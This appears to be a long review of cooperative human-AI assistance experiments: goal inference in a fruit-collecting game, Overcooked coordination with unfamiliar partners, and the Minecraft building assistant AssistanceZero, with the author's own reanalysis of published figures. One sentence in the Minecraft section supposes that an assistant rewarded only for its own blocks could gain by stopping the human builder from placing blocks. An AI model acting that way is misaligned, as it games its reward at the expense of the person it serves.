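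Woodward and colleagues tested the change in each participant's score and found the gain significant at above 99% confidence. If the test was two-sided, a result that strong from ten people implies a 95% confidence interval for the average gain no wider than about 0.1 to 0.7. The assistants almost certainly helped on average, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Treating the two settings as separate groups with the same averages and standard deviations, rather than comparing each person with themselves, would have given only about 98% confidence.

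Chance could have put more people into one order than the other, so practice might explain some of the gain, but probably not much. People alone scored only 0.1 less than a network trained for the same job, which suggests they had little left to learn about collecting fruit.

That comparison also shows that the drop from 4.6 with the artificial principal to 4.2 with people came from the assistants. People were nearly as good at the game as the artificial principal, and in the pairs they contributed 0.3 more than it did. But the assistants contributed 0.7 less with people, so something in the way people played made them less useful.

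### Rounds with the wrong fruit

In 12% of rounds with people (about 24 of 200), the assistant collected only the wrong kind of fruit. When Woodward and colleagues excluded those rounds, the average joint reward was 4.7, of which the person contributed 2.8 and the assistant 1.9.

They don't give the scores for the rounds they removed, but we can calculate them from the published averages. If *x* is the average joint reward in the removed rounds and every round counts equally, then

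0.88 × 4.7 + 0.12 × x = 4.2

so *x* is about 0.5. The same calculation works for each player's part. Because the published figures are rounded, the results could lie anywhere in the ranges in brackets.

| Rounds with a person | Joint reward | Person's part | Assistant's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Without the wrong-fruit rounds | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Wrong-fruit rounds only (calculated) | 0.5 (−0.5 to 1.5) | 3.6 (2.8 to 4.5) | −3.1 (−4.1 to −2.1) |

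An assistant with the wrong goal therefore collected about three wrong fruits per round. It was pursuing the wrong kind of fruit rather than running over it by accident on the way to another kind. The person probably collected nearly as much as when playing alone, although the range is too wide to be sure. If so, the assistant hardly got in the person's way, and almost all of the damage came from the points it lost for collecting the wrong fruit.

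From these figures we can also calculate how often the assistant could be wrong before it stopped helping. If *e* is the share of wrong-fruit rounds, the pair does no better than the person alone when

4.7 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × e = 3.8

This gives *e* = 0.9/4.2, or about 21%. Because the published averages are rounded, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 17% to 28%. The observed 12% is below that range, but not far below. The calculation assumes that the other rounds would go just as well if errors were more common.

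Compared with playing alone, a round with the wrong fruit loses 3.3 points and a round with the right fruit gains only 0.9, so it takes nearly four good rounds to make up for one bad one. Correct help gains little because it overlaps with what the person would have collected anyway, while every wrong fruit is a full loss. The assistant should therefore be about 79% sure of the goal before it commits to one kind of fruit for the whole round.

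That is a much stricter standard than in the theory's worked example, which assumed that the principal wasn't competing for the same fruit. There, an assistant that was 73% sure could expect to gain by collecting lemons. With this experiment's average gains and losses, an assistant that committed at 73% would lower the pair's score by about a quarter of a point, and one that guessed the fruit at random and never switched would lower it by 1.2 points. Since the assistants raised the score, they must have inferred a good deal from people's behaviour.

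### Did coordination transfer to people?

With the wrong-fruit rounds removed, human-assistant pairs scored 4.7 and artificial pairs scored 4.6, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistants coordinate as well with people as with artificial principals, but sometimes fail to infer a person's goal.

The difference between the groups was not significant, and it is unlikely to be large even though the groups were small. The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about 0.1 in favour of the artificial pairs to 0.3 in favour of the pairs with people. Poor coordination therefore can't have hurt people's performance much in the rounds that remained.

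The bigger problem is that Woodward and colleagues chose those rounds after the games were over, based on what the assistant did. (Their project page describes the experiment without this analysis, so they may have added it later.) Removing rounds with an average score of 0.5 was bound to raise the average. They apparently didn't remove the equivalent rounds from the artificial pairs' results, though this probably makes little difference. If the artificial pairs had made the same mistake in 3% of rounds and lost as many points by it, removing those rounds would raise their score from 4.6 to about 4.7.

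The layouts may matter more. When lemons and plums lie close together, it is harder to tell from a person's path which fruit they want. Two players could also find it harder to divide the work in such layouts. Removing the rounds with inference errors would then remove many of the rounds that were hardest to coordinate, so the pairs with a human would be judged on easier rounds than the artificial pairs. Comparing both kinds of pair on the same layouts would settle this, but the published averages don't allow it.

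The 12% also understates how often the assistant was unsure or mistaken, since it leaves out rounds where the assistant switched fruit or collected nothing. These milder failures can't have lowered the assistants' contribution much, because in the remaining rounds it was 1.9, almost the same as with the partners they had trained with.

Woodward and colleagues attribute the inference errors to co-adaptation, meaning that the assistant learned to interpret one particular principal, and people move differently. As in the block example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, one move may suit both goals. Suppose stepping left is the only good opening when lemons count, but one of two good openings when plums count. Starting from even odds, the assistant should be two thirds sure of lemons after seeing a step to the left. But the artificial principal may have always opened to the right when plums counted,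 because both networks benefited from a clear signal. The assistant would then have learned that a step to the left always means lemons. With a person who picks either opening at random when plums count, that conclusion is wrong for a third of the steps to the left. Later moves could correct it, but only if the assistant keeps observing them and can still revise its inference.

This example is invented, and there are other explanations. People may make more careless moves than a trained network, or lead the assistant into situations that were rare in training. It is less likely that the assistants can't tell lemons from plums, because they scored 4.6 with artificial principals on the same kind of images. Pairing each assistant with principals from the other nine training runs would test the co-adaptation explanation without any people. If the wrong-fruit rounds appeared there too, the likely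 cause would be habits specific to each training pair. Woodward and colleagues suggest training assistants with a whole population of partners, but they don't report a cross-pairing test for the fruit game.

### How far the result reaches

With only two possible goals, an assistant that sees a person walk past a plum can be almost sure it should collect lemons. With ten kinds of fruit, the same move would rule out only one, and the assistant would need to see much more before it could help. A 12% error rate with two goals is therefore a poor guide to the rate with ten.

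The rounds also lasted only ten steps, which gave people little time to notice a mistake and show the assistant that it was wrong. In longer rounds, errors could do less harm if the assistant revises its belief, or more if it doesn't. The published averages combine all 20 rounds, so they don't show whether people learned to make themselves clearer. If they did, more than 12% of rounds might go wrong for someone working with the assistant for the first time.

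Each person played with only one assistant, so a pair's low score could have come from either an unclear person or a poorly trained assistant. But the wrong-fruit rounds were probably spread over many of the ten pairs, so replacing one or two bad assistants wouldn't have removed them. By the calculated scores, each of these rounds lowers the assistant's contribution by about five points. If two pairs had produced all 24 of them, the assistants' average contributions would have had a standard deviation of more than 1.2. The published figure is 0.5, and chance alone would give about 0.4 if every pair had the same underlying error rate.

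Woodward and colleagues don't state how they picked the ten assistants. Since 64% of the image-based training runs failed, the chance that ten unselected runs would all succeed is about 1 in 27,000. Yet the artificial pairs averaged 4.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.2, which rules out failed runs among them. The ten must have come from runs that worked, or from copies saved before a run collapsed. The gain of 0.4 therefore describes assistants that had already passed a test with an artificial partner. This selection doesn't undermine the result with people, because a designer can spot a failed run without testing it on anyone.

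The experiment also did not measure the person's effort, although saving effort is one of Woodward and colleagues' main arguments for this kind of assistant. In their companion game in a row of five cells, they counted the principal's moves and found a large reduction, but that principal was artificial and was penalized for each move. In the fruit game, moving carried no penalty and a round lasted ten steps regardless of how well it went. The person's smaller share of the reward could mean that they relaxed and left some fruit to the assistant, or equally that they walked just as far and found less fruit when they got there.

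### Replications and later studies

Seven years later, there appears to be no published replication or reanalysis of this experiment. No later study seems to combine all of its main features: a silent human principal with a hidden goal, an assistant that sees only images, and separate bodies for the two players. For instance, the image-based game of Zhang and colleagues used a simulated person. Several studies share some of these features and are relevant to two questions that LILA's experiment left open: what happens when the assistant guesses wrong, and whether the assistant saves effort.

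*CAPIR* (2012) reported the problem of wrong guesses before LILA. Participants played a shepherd hunting ghosts with a dog, which had to infer which ghost the person was after, apparently from the game's internal state rather than images. They played five levels twice, once with a program controlling the dog and once with an expert human player, without knowing which was which. On the first three levels, the program was nearly as fast as the expert. On the fourth, it tended to start with the wrong ghost and needed several turns to recognise the mistake, while the expert settled on the right one sooner. Unlike the assistants in LILA's wrong-fruit rounds, the dog had time to recover, so the mistake delayed the players but did not make them lose the game.

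One possible remedy is to show people what the assistant believes, so that they can correct it. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) tested this with 279 people, far more than LILA's ten. Each participant walked to one of several workstations, and an agent had to infer which one from the person's path and fetch the right tool. Only some participants could see the agent's current guess. Seeing it improved people's impression of the collaboration but not their performance. This suggests that people may not know how to move differently even when they can see that the agent is wrong.

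Other experiments with people have used larger hidden-goal tasks in household simulators. In *NOPA* (2023), a helper has to infer a goal such as setting a table or stocking a fridge while the other player works on it, and the evaluation includes an experiment with people. *GOMA* (2024) had 12 people each work with five assistants in random order. These assistants could exchange messages with their partners, so a person could clear up a misunderstanding in words, whereas LILA's participants could only keep moving and hope that the assistant would infer their goal.

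The closest recent work with camera images comes from *shared autonomy*, where a person and a program steer the same robot. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 12 people control a robot arm with a joystick. The robot had two cameras but was never told the task. A language model proposed possible goals from a text description of the scene, and the program updated each goal's probability from the person's joystick movements. The robot helped only when one goal's probability exceeded 80%, and its own movement then made up just 10% of the combined command. If the person's movements fitted none of the proposed goals, the robot returned full control to the person.

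That threshold is very close to the 79% calculated above for the fruit game, but an error has quite different consequences. A person holding the joystick can override the robot at once, whereas a fruit collector can't undo collecting a plum. Even so, errors made tasks take longer when the robot took over completely. CASPER, an earlier system that carries out the whole action once it has settled on a goal, often chose the wrong task, and people had to override it until it found the right one. With the more cautious method, people succeeded about as often and as quickly as with the joystick alone, but spent less time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred it. Fu and colleagues had put printed markers on the objects to keep recognition errors out of the comparison, so the study provides little evidence about inferring goals from raw images.

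In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured effort, which LILA's experiment did not. They showed 17 novices a picture of a tidied table and asked them to recreate the arrangement. The robot never received the picture. It saw the table through cameras, but people also gave it spoken commands, so they told it part of the goal directly. With assistance, people completed slightly less of the task than with the joystick alone (91.3% against 96.3%) and took slightly longer (324.5 seconds against 305.9).

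The effort measures, however, favored the assistant. With it, people used the joystick for 41.7% of the time and spoke for another 14.8%. If steering without the assistant takes constant input, active control fell from about 306 seconds to 183, or by 40%. People also reported less mental and physical effort, though they trusted the system less than direct control. In LILA's experiment, the score rose by 0.4, but nobody measured effort. Song and colleagues' results show that performance and effort savings can move in opposite directions, so LILA's higher score doesn't show how much work the fruit collectors saved.

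## Assistants paired with people unlike their training partners

Woodward and colleagues attributed the rounds in which assistants chose the wrong fruit to co-adaptation, since each assistant had learned the habits of a single partner. Most experiments on this problem use Overcooked, the kitchen game described earlier, where both players know that the goal is to deliver soup. These experiments therefore test coordination but not goal inference.

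### How two agents settle on a private habit

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, give the example of two agents who meet head-on and have to get past each other. Suppose each can keep to its own left or its own right, and they pass only if both choose the same side. If the first goes left with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, they pass with probability

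pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in *p* is 2q − 1, so each agent gains from going left more often when the other goes left more than half the time. If random starting weights put both agents at 0.52, training raises *p*, which gives the second agent a stronger reason to raise *q*, and this continues until both always go left. If they start at 0.48, they end up always going right. Both habits earn the maximum reward, so the designer can't detect a problem from the training score.

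An agent trained in a pair that goes left will collide with any partner who keeps right. It also hasn't practiced recovering, because its training partner stopped going right early on. Simmons and colleagues call such a habit a "secret handshake".

With a mixture of training partners, an agent can earn more reward by remembering what its partner did. If half of the partners always go left and half always go right, an agent that ignores its partner passes in 5 of 10 meetings on average, whichever side it chooses. An agent that remembers the first meeting can match its partner from the second one on, and passes in 9.5 on average. This only works if the partner keeps to one side, because if both players switch after a collision, they collide again.

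Self-play works much better in competitive games such as Go than in cooperative ones. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent picks the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks a move that earns 8 points if its partner replies well, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1.

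### Training with an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues built the version of Overcooked that later studies adapted. Each soup needs three onions and 20 steps of cooking, and earns 20 points. They recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, about 16 games in each, and used half of the recordings to train a network to predict a person's next action, a method called *behaviour cloning*. They then trained an assistant with this clone as its partner. A second clone, made from the other half, served only as a test partner. All inputs were symbolic. The assistant received 20 grids describing the kitchen, and the clones received 64 hand-chosen features, such as the direction and distance to the nearest onion.

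Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the test clone they struggled to match an assistant that imitated people. The assistant trained with a clone did much better than either.

Sixty people then each played with one of three agents in all five kitchens. In three kitchens, the clone-trained assistant outscored the two agents trained without human data, and in the other two it roughly matched the better of them. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation.

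The self-play agents had habits like those in the passing example. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, a loop-shaped kitchen, they usually expected traffic to go one way for a given part of the job, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. Unlike the clone, people could learn to work around these habits. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is why the gap was smaller with people than with the clone.

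A clone acts more erratically than a trained agent, so they also considered whether it had helped simply by putting the assistant in more varied situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely because an agent trained with a population of partners had also failed. But Strouse and colleagues reported that this population had only three members, and they then tried a much larger one.

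### Fictitious co-play

Their method uses no human data. It has two stages, which break down into four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed. Each trains for a billion steps, and the program saves a copy every ten million.
2. Keep three copies of each agent: the untrained first one, the fully trained last one, and the one whose reward came closest to half of the last one's. This gives 96 partners.
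3. Freeze all the partners, so that they no longer learn.
4. Start a new agent. For each game, draw a partner at random, play, and update only the new agent. Repeat until it stops improving.

Partners trained from different seeds have different habits, and their saved copies add different levels of skill without further training. Since the partners never change, the new agent must do all the adapting. A recurrent layer lets it work out during a game what kind of partner it has.

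This agent saw images. It received 56 × 56 colour pixels covering the seven-by-seven cells around it, while people saw the whole kitchen from above. (People found the agent's moving view disorienting.)

With only the 32 fully trained partners in the training pool, the new agent and a clone of human players delivered 4.7 soups per game. Adding the early copies raised this to 10.6. A pool of just 12 partners, made from four agents copied at three skill levels each, still gave 8.4, which suggests that variety in skill mattered more here than variety in habits. A likely reason is that people stood still for most of the human games, which fully trained partners rarely do.

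In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with agents trained by self-play, with a jointly trained population of 32, or with a clone. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the other three, although the preference over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = 0.047).

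That clone learned from much less data than Carroll's. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used only half of them for the training partner. The experiment shows that a varied pool can beat a clone made from a few games, but not how the pool would compare with a better clone.

### Generating new partners

A pool of 96 partners may still leave gaps. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fills them with a partner generator called GAMMA. One network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, *z*, that represents the player's style. A second network predicts the player's next action from *z* and the game so far. After training, each new value of *z* gives a new partner, often a blend of recorded ones, so the assistant trains with a different partner in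 every game. If recordings of people are available, the program can adjust the generator to them and draw *z* from the region that corresponds to human players.

The assistant's policy takes the game state as input rather than an image. Eighty people played one-minute games with nine agents in two kitchens. In the harder kitchen, players can make onion or tomato soup, and the wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The best assistant trained directly on a simulated pool scored 64 there. Training with GAMMA on the same pool raised the score to 88. The version that also used human recordings did best, beating the best agent trained without GAMMA by 43% in this kitchen and 60% in the other.

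Among the methods without a generator, training with a clone worked best in the harder kitchen, contrary to what Strouse and colleagues had found. The difference may come from the data, since Liang and colleagues assumed 20 to 50 recorded games, or it may come from the kitchen. One of the simulated pools contained no partner who used tomatoes, and neither the assistant trained on it nor its GAMMA version learned to use them. The generator can blend the styles in its data, but here it did not produce partners who used an ingredient missing from that data.

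### Working out the partner's type

GAMMA's assistant has to learn by itself how to adapt during a game. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives its assistant an explicit procedure for adapting. The method, TALENTS, also learns a space of styles from recorded games between artificial agents, but then divides that space into *K* clusters, each representing a type of partner. During training, the assistant is given its partner's cluster and learns which actions to favour or avoid with that type of partner.

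With a new partner, the assistant gives each type a weight, starting with equal weights. For each type, the network predicts how likely the partner's next action is. Once the partner has acted, the program updates the weights in two steps:

w̃ ∝ w · P(action | type)^η

w′ = (1 − α) · w̃ + α / K

With η = 1, the first line is Bayes' rule, which assistants in the theory also use to infer goals. The second line moves a small share α of the total weight back towards an even split. The assistant then plays its response to the type with the most weight.

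The second step matters when people change their strategy. Suppose there are two types, and each action has probability 0.8 under the type it fits and 0.2 under the other. After 20 actions that fit type A, it takes another 20 that fit type B to return to even odds using Bayes' rule alone. With α = 0.1, the weight of type B never falls below 5%, and two actions that fit it are enough to put it ahead. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the assistant's simulated partner halfway through a game. A version without the second step kept its first conclusion and scored lower in the second half.

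Their Overcooked has two recipes, orders that expire and food that burns. The assistant observes the state of the kitchen and its partner's actions. These are the average scores with simulated partners that were not part of the training:

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response to a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |

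In Forced Coordination, neither player can make a dish alone. The three methods rank in the reverse order there, perhaps because each player has only one useful role in that kitchen and adapting to unfamiliar partners interferes with performing it.

The human study had 119 participants. Each played one of three kitchens (the study left out Ring) for four minutes with each assistant, and a speed limit kept the agents at a human pace. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two assistants. Participants also rated it as more fluent and more trustworthy than the best response to a pool, but Li and colleagues do not report a significant difference from GAMMA on either rating. They removed participants who were inactive or failed an attention check. If they used the standard analysis for this design, their test statistics imply that 86 people remained for the scores and 64 for the ratings.

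### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

All the assistants described so far trained in the same kitchens where people later played with them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary both the partner and the kitchen in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (not the Zhang paper that introduced MindZero). Their method, CECP, follows the steps of fictitious co-play, except that the partners and the assistant all train in randomly generated kitchens. The small partner pool has six agents, each saved at three stages of training. The assistant receives a symbolic grid and also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can only do well by anticipating its partner's move.

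A simpler method, CEC, trains one agent by self-play in many kitchens, and earlier work had found that this alone helped with new partners. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a small game where two players score only by standing on the same one of two goal cells. CEC did well with familiar partners when the cells were in new places. When the partners were also new, it scored about half as much as CECP. Training in varied surroundings therefore did not stop self-play agents in this game from forming habits that new partners didn't share.

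In the test with people, 73 participants each played one kitchen, either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, once with each of six agents. CECP had the highest average score in both kitchens, and its lead over the other methods was statistically significant, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of its five rivals had trained specifically for them. The significance test treated the six sets of games as if different people had played them, which usually makes a difference harder to detect. Participants also rated CECP highest for adapting to them and lowest for being frustrating and getting in the way.

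More disagreement among training partners doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the members of each pool disagree about what to do in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means they all act alike. CECP's pool averaged 0.30, about the same as fictitious co-play's 0.31 and below the 0.43 of CoMeDi, a method designed to produce incompatible partners.

CECP's assistant learned to judge its partner's skill. In one situation, two pots were short of onions. The assistant used the nearer pot when its partner was well trained, relying on the partner to bring the last onion, but with a poorly trained partner it took its onion to the other pot, which needed only one more, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Its estimates of people's skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported.

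### Is a more human-like assistant a better partner?

Training an assistant with human data or human-like partners is often meant to make it act more as people expect. bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming*, using a game where two players herd three to five cows into a circle. Both players know the goal but must anticipate which cow the other will chase. People saw the field in first person, while the trained agents received positions and velocities as numbers.

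The three agents moved the same way and differed only in how they chose the next cow. One followed rules derived from human play, one was trained by self-play, and one was trained alongside the rule-based agent. Sixty-two people each played with one of them. The rule-based agent's choices and paths were most like those of human pairs, followed by those of the agent trained with it, and then those of the self-play agent.

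That order is unsurprising, since the rules came from watching people. It also doesn't show which agent helped most, because bin Kamruddin and colleagues did not compare how quickly the teams finished. Participants behaved much the same with all three agents. The only significant difference was in games with five cows, where people paired with the rule-based agent made more typical choices than people paired with the agent trained alongside it. People paired with the self-play agent did not differ significantly from either group. The fictitious co-play agent trained without human data and did well with people, which also suggests that an assistant doesn't have to learn from people to be useful to them.

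### Do rankings from simulation hold with people?

Five of these studies tested their methods both with simulated partners and with people.

| Study | Assistant's input | Best with simulated partners | People | Best with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | symbolic | clone-trained | 60 | clone-trained, but about level in two of five kitchens |
| Strouse and colleagues | images | fictitious co-play | 114 | fictitious co-play |
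| Liang and colleagues | game state | GAMMA, compared with the same pools without it | 80 | GAMMA with human recordings |
| Li and colleagues | game state | TALENTS, except in Forced Coordination | 119 | TALENTS |
| Zhang and colleagues | symbolic | CECP | 73 | CECP |

In four of the five studies, the overall winner in simulation also won with people. The fifth, GAMMA, had no comparable simulated test of its best version. The four studies compared three, four, three and six methods with people, so if results in simulation were unrelated to results with people, all four winners would match only one time in 216. But this calculation ignores how methods are selected for testing with people. Strouse and colleagues state that they used simulated partners to choose which agents to test, and a new method that loses to its rivals is less likely to be published. As a result, a method that does badly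 in simulation but well with people would probably never be discovered.

The size of an advantage is less predictable. With people, it shrank in Carroll's study, but GAMMA's advantage over simulated pools grew. The ranking below first place isn't stable either, because results for clone-trained agents conflict.

Clones are a poor substitute for people in two ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that, in three kitchens, clones covered only some of the ways people divide cooking and delivering. An assistant trained with one clone can also exploit weaknesses that a second clone shares, so Liang and colleagues chose not to evaluate such assistants with clones. Tests with people are also limited, because many use the same few kitchens. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), for example,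 tested 40 participants in the same two kitchens as GAMMA.

How assistants rank in simulation also depends on which simulated partners the researchers choose. Simmons and colleagues split the controls of a lunar lander, so that the assistant fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters. The assistant receives eight numbers describing the lander, plus its partner's last action. The researchers trained some assistants with partners that have human-like reaction delays and can't see small changes in speed or tilt, and trained others using fictitious co-play. With new partners of the kind they had trained with, the fictitious co-play assistants scored 280 and the others scored 203. With unfamiliar kinds of partners, the fictitious co-play assistants scored 233 and the others scored 267. Most of this difference comes from the partners, since the delayed ones are harder for every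 assistant. When assistants trained by each method played with the same partners, of kinds new to both, their scores were statistically indistinguishable.

Simmons and colleagues have designed a study to compare such rankings directly with human results. A hundred people will play alone and with four types of assistant, each type represented by ten separately trained assistants. They do not appear to have published any results yet. The only human data in their paper come from 20 people who played alone, and the partners with delays played more like these people than ordinary trained agents did.

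### Would varied partners prevent wrong goal inferences?

None of these experiments hides the reward from the assistant. Strouse and colleagues say their agents are not designed to infer what people want in general. The closest case is GAMMA's kitchen with two soups, where the assistant has to notice which one its partner is making. Training with more varied partners helped there, but because either soup earns points, the assistant can also start one itself and let the person join in. In the fruit game, choosing first and hoping the principal follows would lose points half the time.

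Training with varied partners could correct the kind of mistake that Woodward and colleagues suspected. In the earlier example, every principal stepped left first for lemons. The assistant's only training partner never did so for plums, so in training a first step to the left always meant lemons. If half of the principals in a pool also stepped left first for plums, the assistant would learn the correct probability of lemons after such a step, two thirds.

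The proportions of training partners matter, however. If only one principal in ten opened to the left for plums, the assistant would learn a probability of 1/1.1, or 91%. Committing to one fruit becomes the better choice above 79%, so the assistant would commit too early, even though its training had included both openings. A rare type of partner does less harm in the passing example, because the assistant notices the collision and can change sides, whereas the fruit collector gets no such signal during the round.

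The early copies that helped so much in Overcooked may also be less useful here. In Overcooked, the assistant knows the recipe and can do most of the cooking while a weak partner stands still. When the goal is hidden, the assistant needs the partner's help to know what to do. An untrained principal moves the same way whatever the goal is, so including many of them would teach the assistant to trust every principal's moves less. In the theory's example, one step towards the lemons made the assistant 73% sure that lemons were the goal. If a third of principals moved at random, it should be only 66% sure. This caution would prevent some mistakes, but it would also delay help for people whose behaviour is clear.

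Zhang and colleagues found that CECP's internal state captures a broad level of skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do next, so it doesn't identify the partner's goal. The update rule in TALENTS looks more promising because it would work equally well with goals, including changing ones, in place of partner types. But the assistant would need to track every combination of goal and style, and in a ten-step round it would see few moves that could help it tell them apart.

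A direct test would be to train some fruit-game assistants with one principal and others with a pool of principals, then count the wrong-fruit rounds when each kind plays with people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in wrong-fruit rounds from 12% to 6%, the experiment would need about 350 rounds with each kind of assistant, or 18 people playing 20 rounds each. It would need more rounds if some people or assistants are especially prone to errors. Woodward and colleagues had 200 rounds in total with assistants.

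## Inferring a building plan from a human player in Minecraft

The fruit game has two possible goals, and most of the Overcooked experiments have no goal to infer. A person's real wishes have many parts, and an assistant usually has to start helping before it knows them all. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this problem in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with cubic blocks. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), a person builds a house from one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, and the assistant never sees the plan.

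The assistant receives a symbolic observation of every cell instead of images, so the game tests goal inference on a large scale without requiring the assistant to recognise objects in pixels. The person plays in the normal three-dimensional view, with the plan overlaid as a transparent blueprint.

### A house as a hidden goal

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each of the 1,100 cells holds one of ten block types, including air. At every step, a player can stay put, move in one of six directions, place a block or break one. Counting each choice of cell and block type separately gives more than 20,000 actions, most of which are out of reach or invalid at any given moment. For each cell, the assistant's input includes the block type, which player is standing there, and which player last changed it. The assistant can therefore see directly what the person has built, whereas the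 assistants in the fruit game had to infer each move by comparing images.

The plans come from a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft for an earlier study, shrunk to fit where necessary. The collection contains far fewer plans than the 10⁴⁰⁰ that the grid allows. Real houses are also much more regular than random piles of blocks, so once someone has built two corners and part of a wall, an assistant that has seen many houses can guess much of the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the houses for training and testing separate, so the assistant can't succeed by recalling a plan.

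The joint reward for a step is the progress the two players make towards the plan θ:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Here *d* is the smallest number of blocks left to place or break to finish the house, *s* is the state before the step, and *s′* is the state after it. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would penalise progress.) A correct action earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1, although the appendix gives 0 for placing the wrong type of block in a cell that should hold a block.

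Without discounting, these rewards add up to the difference between the first and last distances, so a finished house earns the same total whether the assistant placed half the blocks or none. With discounting, the assistant earns more by helping to finish the house sooner. The discount γ in training was 0.95 per step, which means a block placed 14 steps later counts about half as much. The reward has no term for the person's effort, and any effort saved is a by-product of finishing sooner.

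### Why ordinary training produced an idle assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a network to imitate recorded builders and used it as a fixed principal. This left the assistant with the single-player problem described in the theory of assistance games, so they could train it with PPO, the method that ColorGrid's agents used, but PPO failed. With a PPO-trained assistant that had a memory, the simulated builder took 203 actions per house, compared with 200 alone, and the assistant built 0.0% of the house.

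An untrained assistant has to guess both the right cell and the right type of block, so nearly everything it places or breaks is a mistake. PPO makes actions that turn out badly less likely, so the assistant soon stops building and, like ColorGrid's follower, never learns that some blocks are predictable.

The reward signal is weak even for an assistant that has begun to understand the plan. If 55% of the blocks it places are correct, its average reward per block is 0.1. Each block's reward is either +1 or −1, so the assistant must place about 400 blocks before the average is two standard errors above zero. The person's successes and mistakes also count toward the joint reward, which adds more noise.

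Laidlaw and colleagues improved the PPO assistant slightly by removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. The best PPO assistant built 7.2% of the house and reduced the builder's actions to 191. They point out that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks is risky, because it may then earn more by stopping the builder from placing blocks.

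When the PPO network also had to predict the plan, the best assistant's share fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. Predicting the goal apparently isn't enough, because PPO still has to learn from the same noisy reward how to act on that prediction.

### Predicting the plan, then searching

The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates the two jobs. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in Go and chess by combining a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*. This search simulates sequences of moves one after another and spends more simulations on moves that look promising. AlphaZero can run these simulations because it is given the rules and can check who has won. In MBAG, the assistant is given the rules for how blocks behave, but not what the person will do next or which blocks are correct.

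AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. A recurrent network reads the history of the round and has four outputs, or *heads*:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for each cell, a probability for each block type in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the person might take next.

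The goal head outputs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 in all, instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. This loses some information, because separate probabilities can't express that two walls must have the same height. But the reward is a sum over cells, so a cell's probabilities are enough to calculate the average reward for placing a block there. If a cell is empty and the network gives a 70% probability that the plan has stone there and 30% that it has air, placing stone earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

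Each simulation in the search runs as follows:

1. The program picks the assistant's action *a* with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of *a* in earlier simulations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and π comes from the policy head. N(h, a) counts how often the search has tried *a* after the history *h*, and N(h) is the total for all actions.
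2. It draws an action for the person from the human-action head.
3. It works out the new state from the rules and estimates the reward from the goal head.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation the search hasn't visited, where the value head estimates the rest.
5. It uses the result to update Q for every action along the way.

The second part of the formula in step 1 makes the search try actions it has rarely tried. With *c* = 1 and 16 simulations so far, an action with a policy probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.2 if the search has tried it nine times. An action with a policy probability of 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.4 if the search has tried it once. The program tries the second action next unless its Q is more than 0.2 lower than the first action's. After 100 simulations, the assistant chooses an action mostly according to how often the search tried each one.

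In step 3, the program scores the person's simulated moves with the probabilities the network gives after each move, because the person knows the plan and their moves are evidence about it. Suppose the network gives stone a probability of 30% in some cell, and the simulated person then puts stone there. Scored with the earlier probability, the move would look like a probable mistake. The assistant's own moves reveal nothing new about the plan, so the program scores them with the probabilities from before the move.

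Between rounds of play, training adjusts the network to reduce a sum of five terms:

| Term | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| D(π search ‖ π) | moves the policy head towards the actions the search chose | 1 |
| (V − reward to come)² | makes the value head predict the discounted reward | 0.01 |
| −log p(θ) | makes the goal head predict the true plan | 3 |
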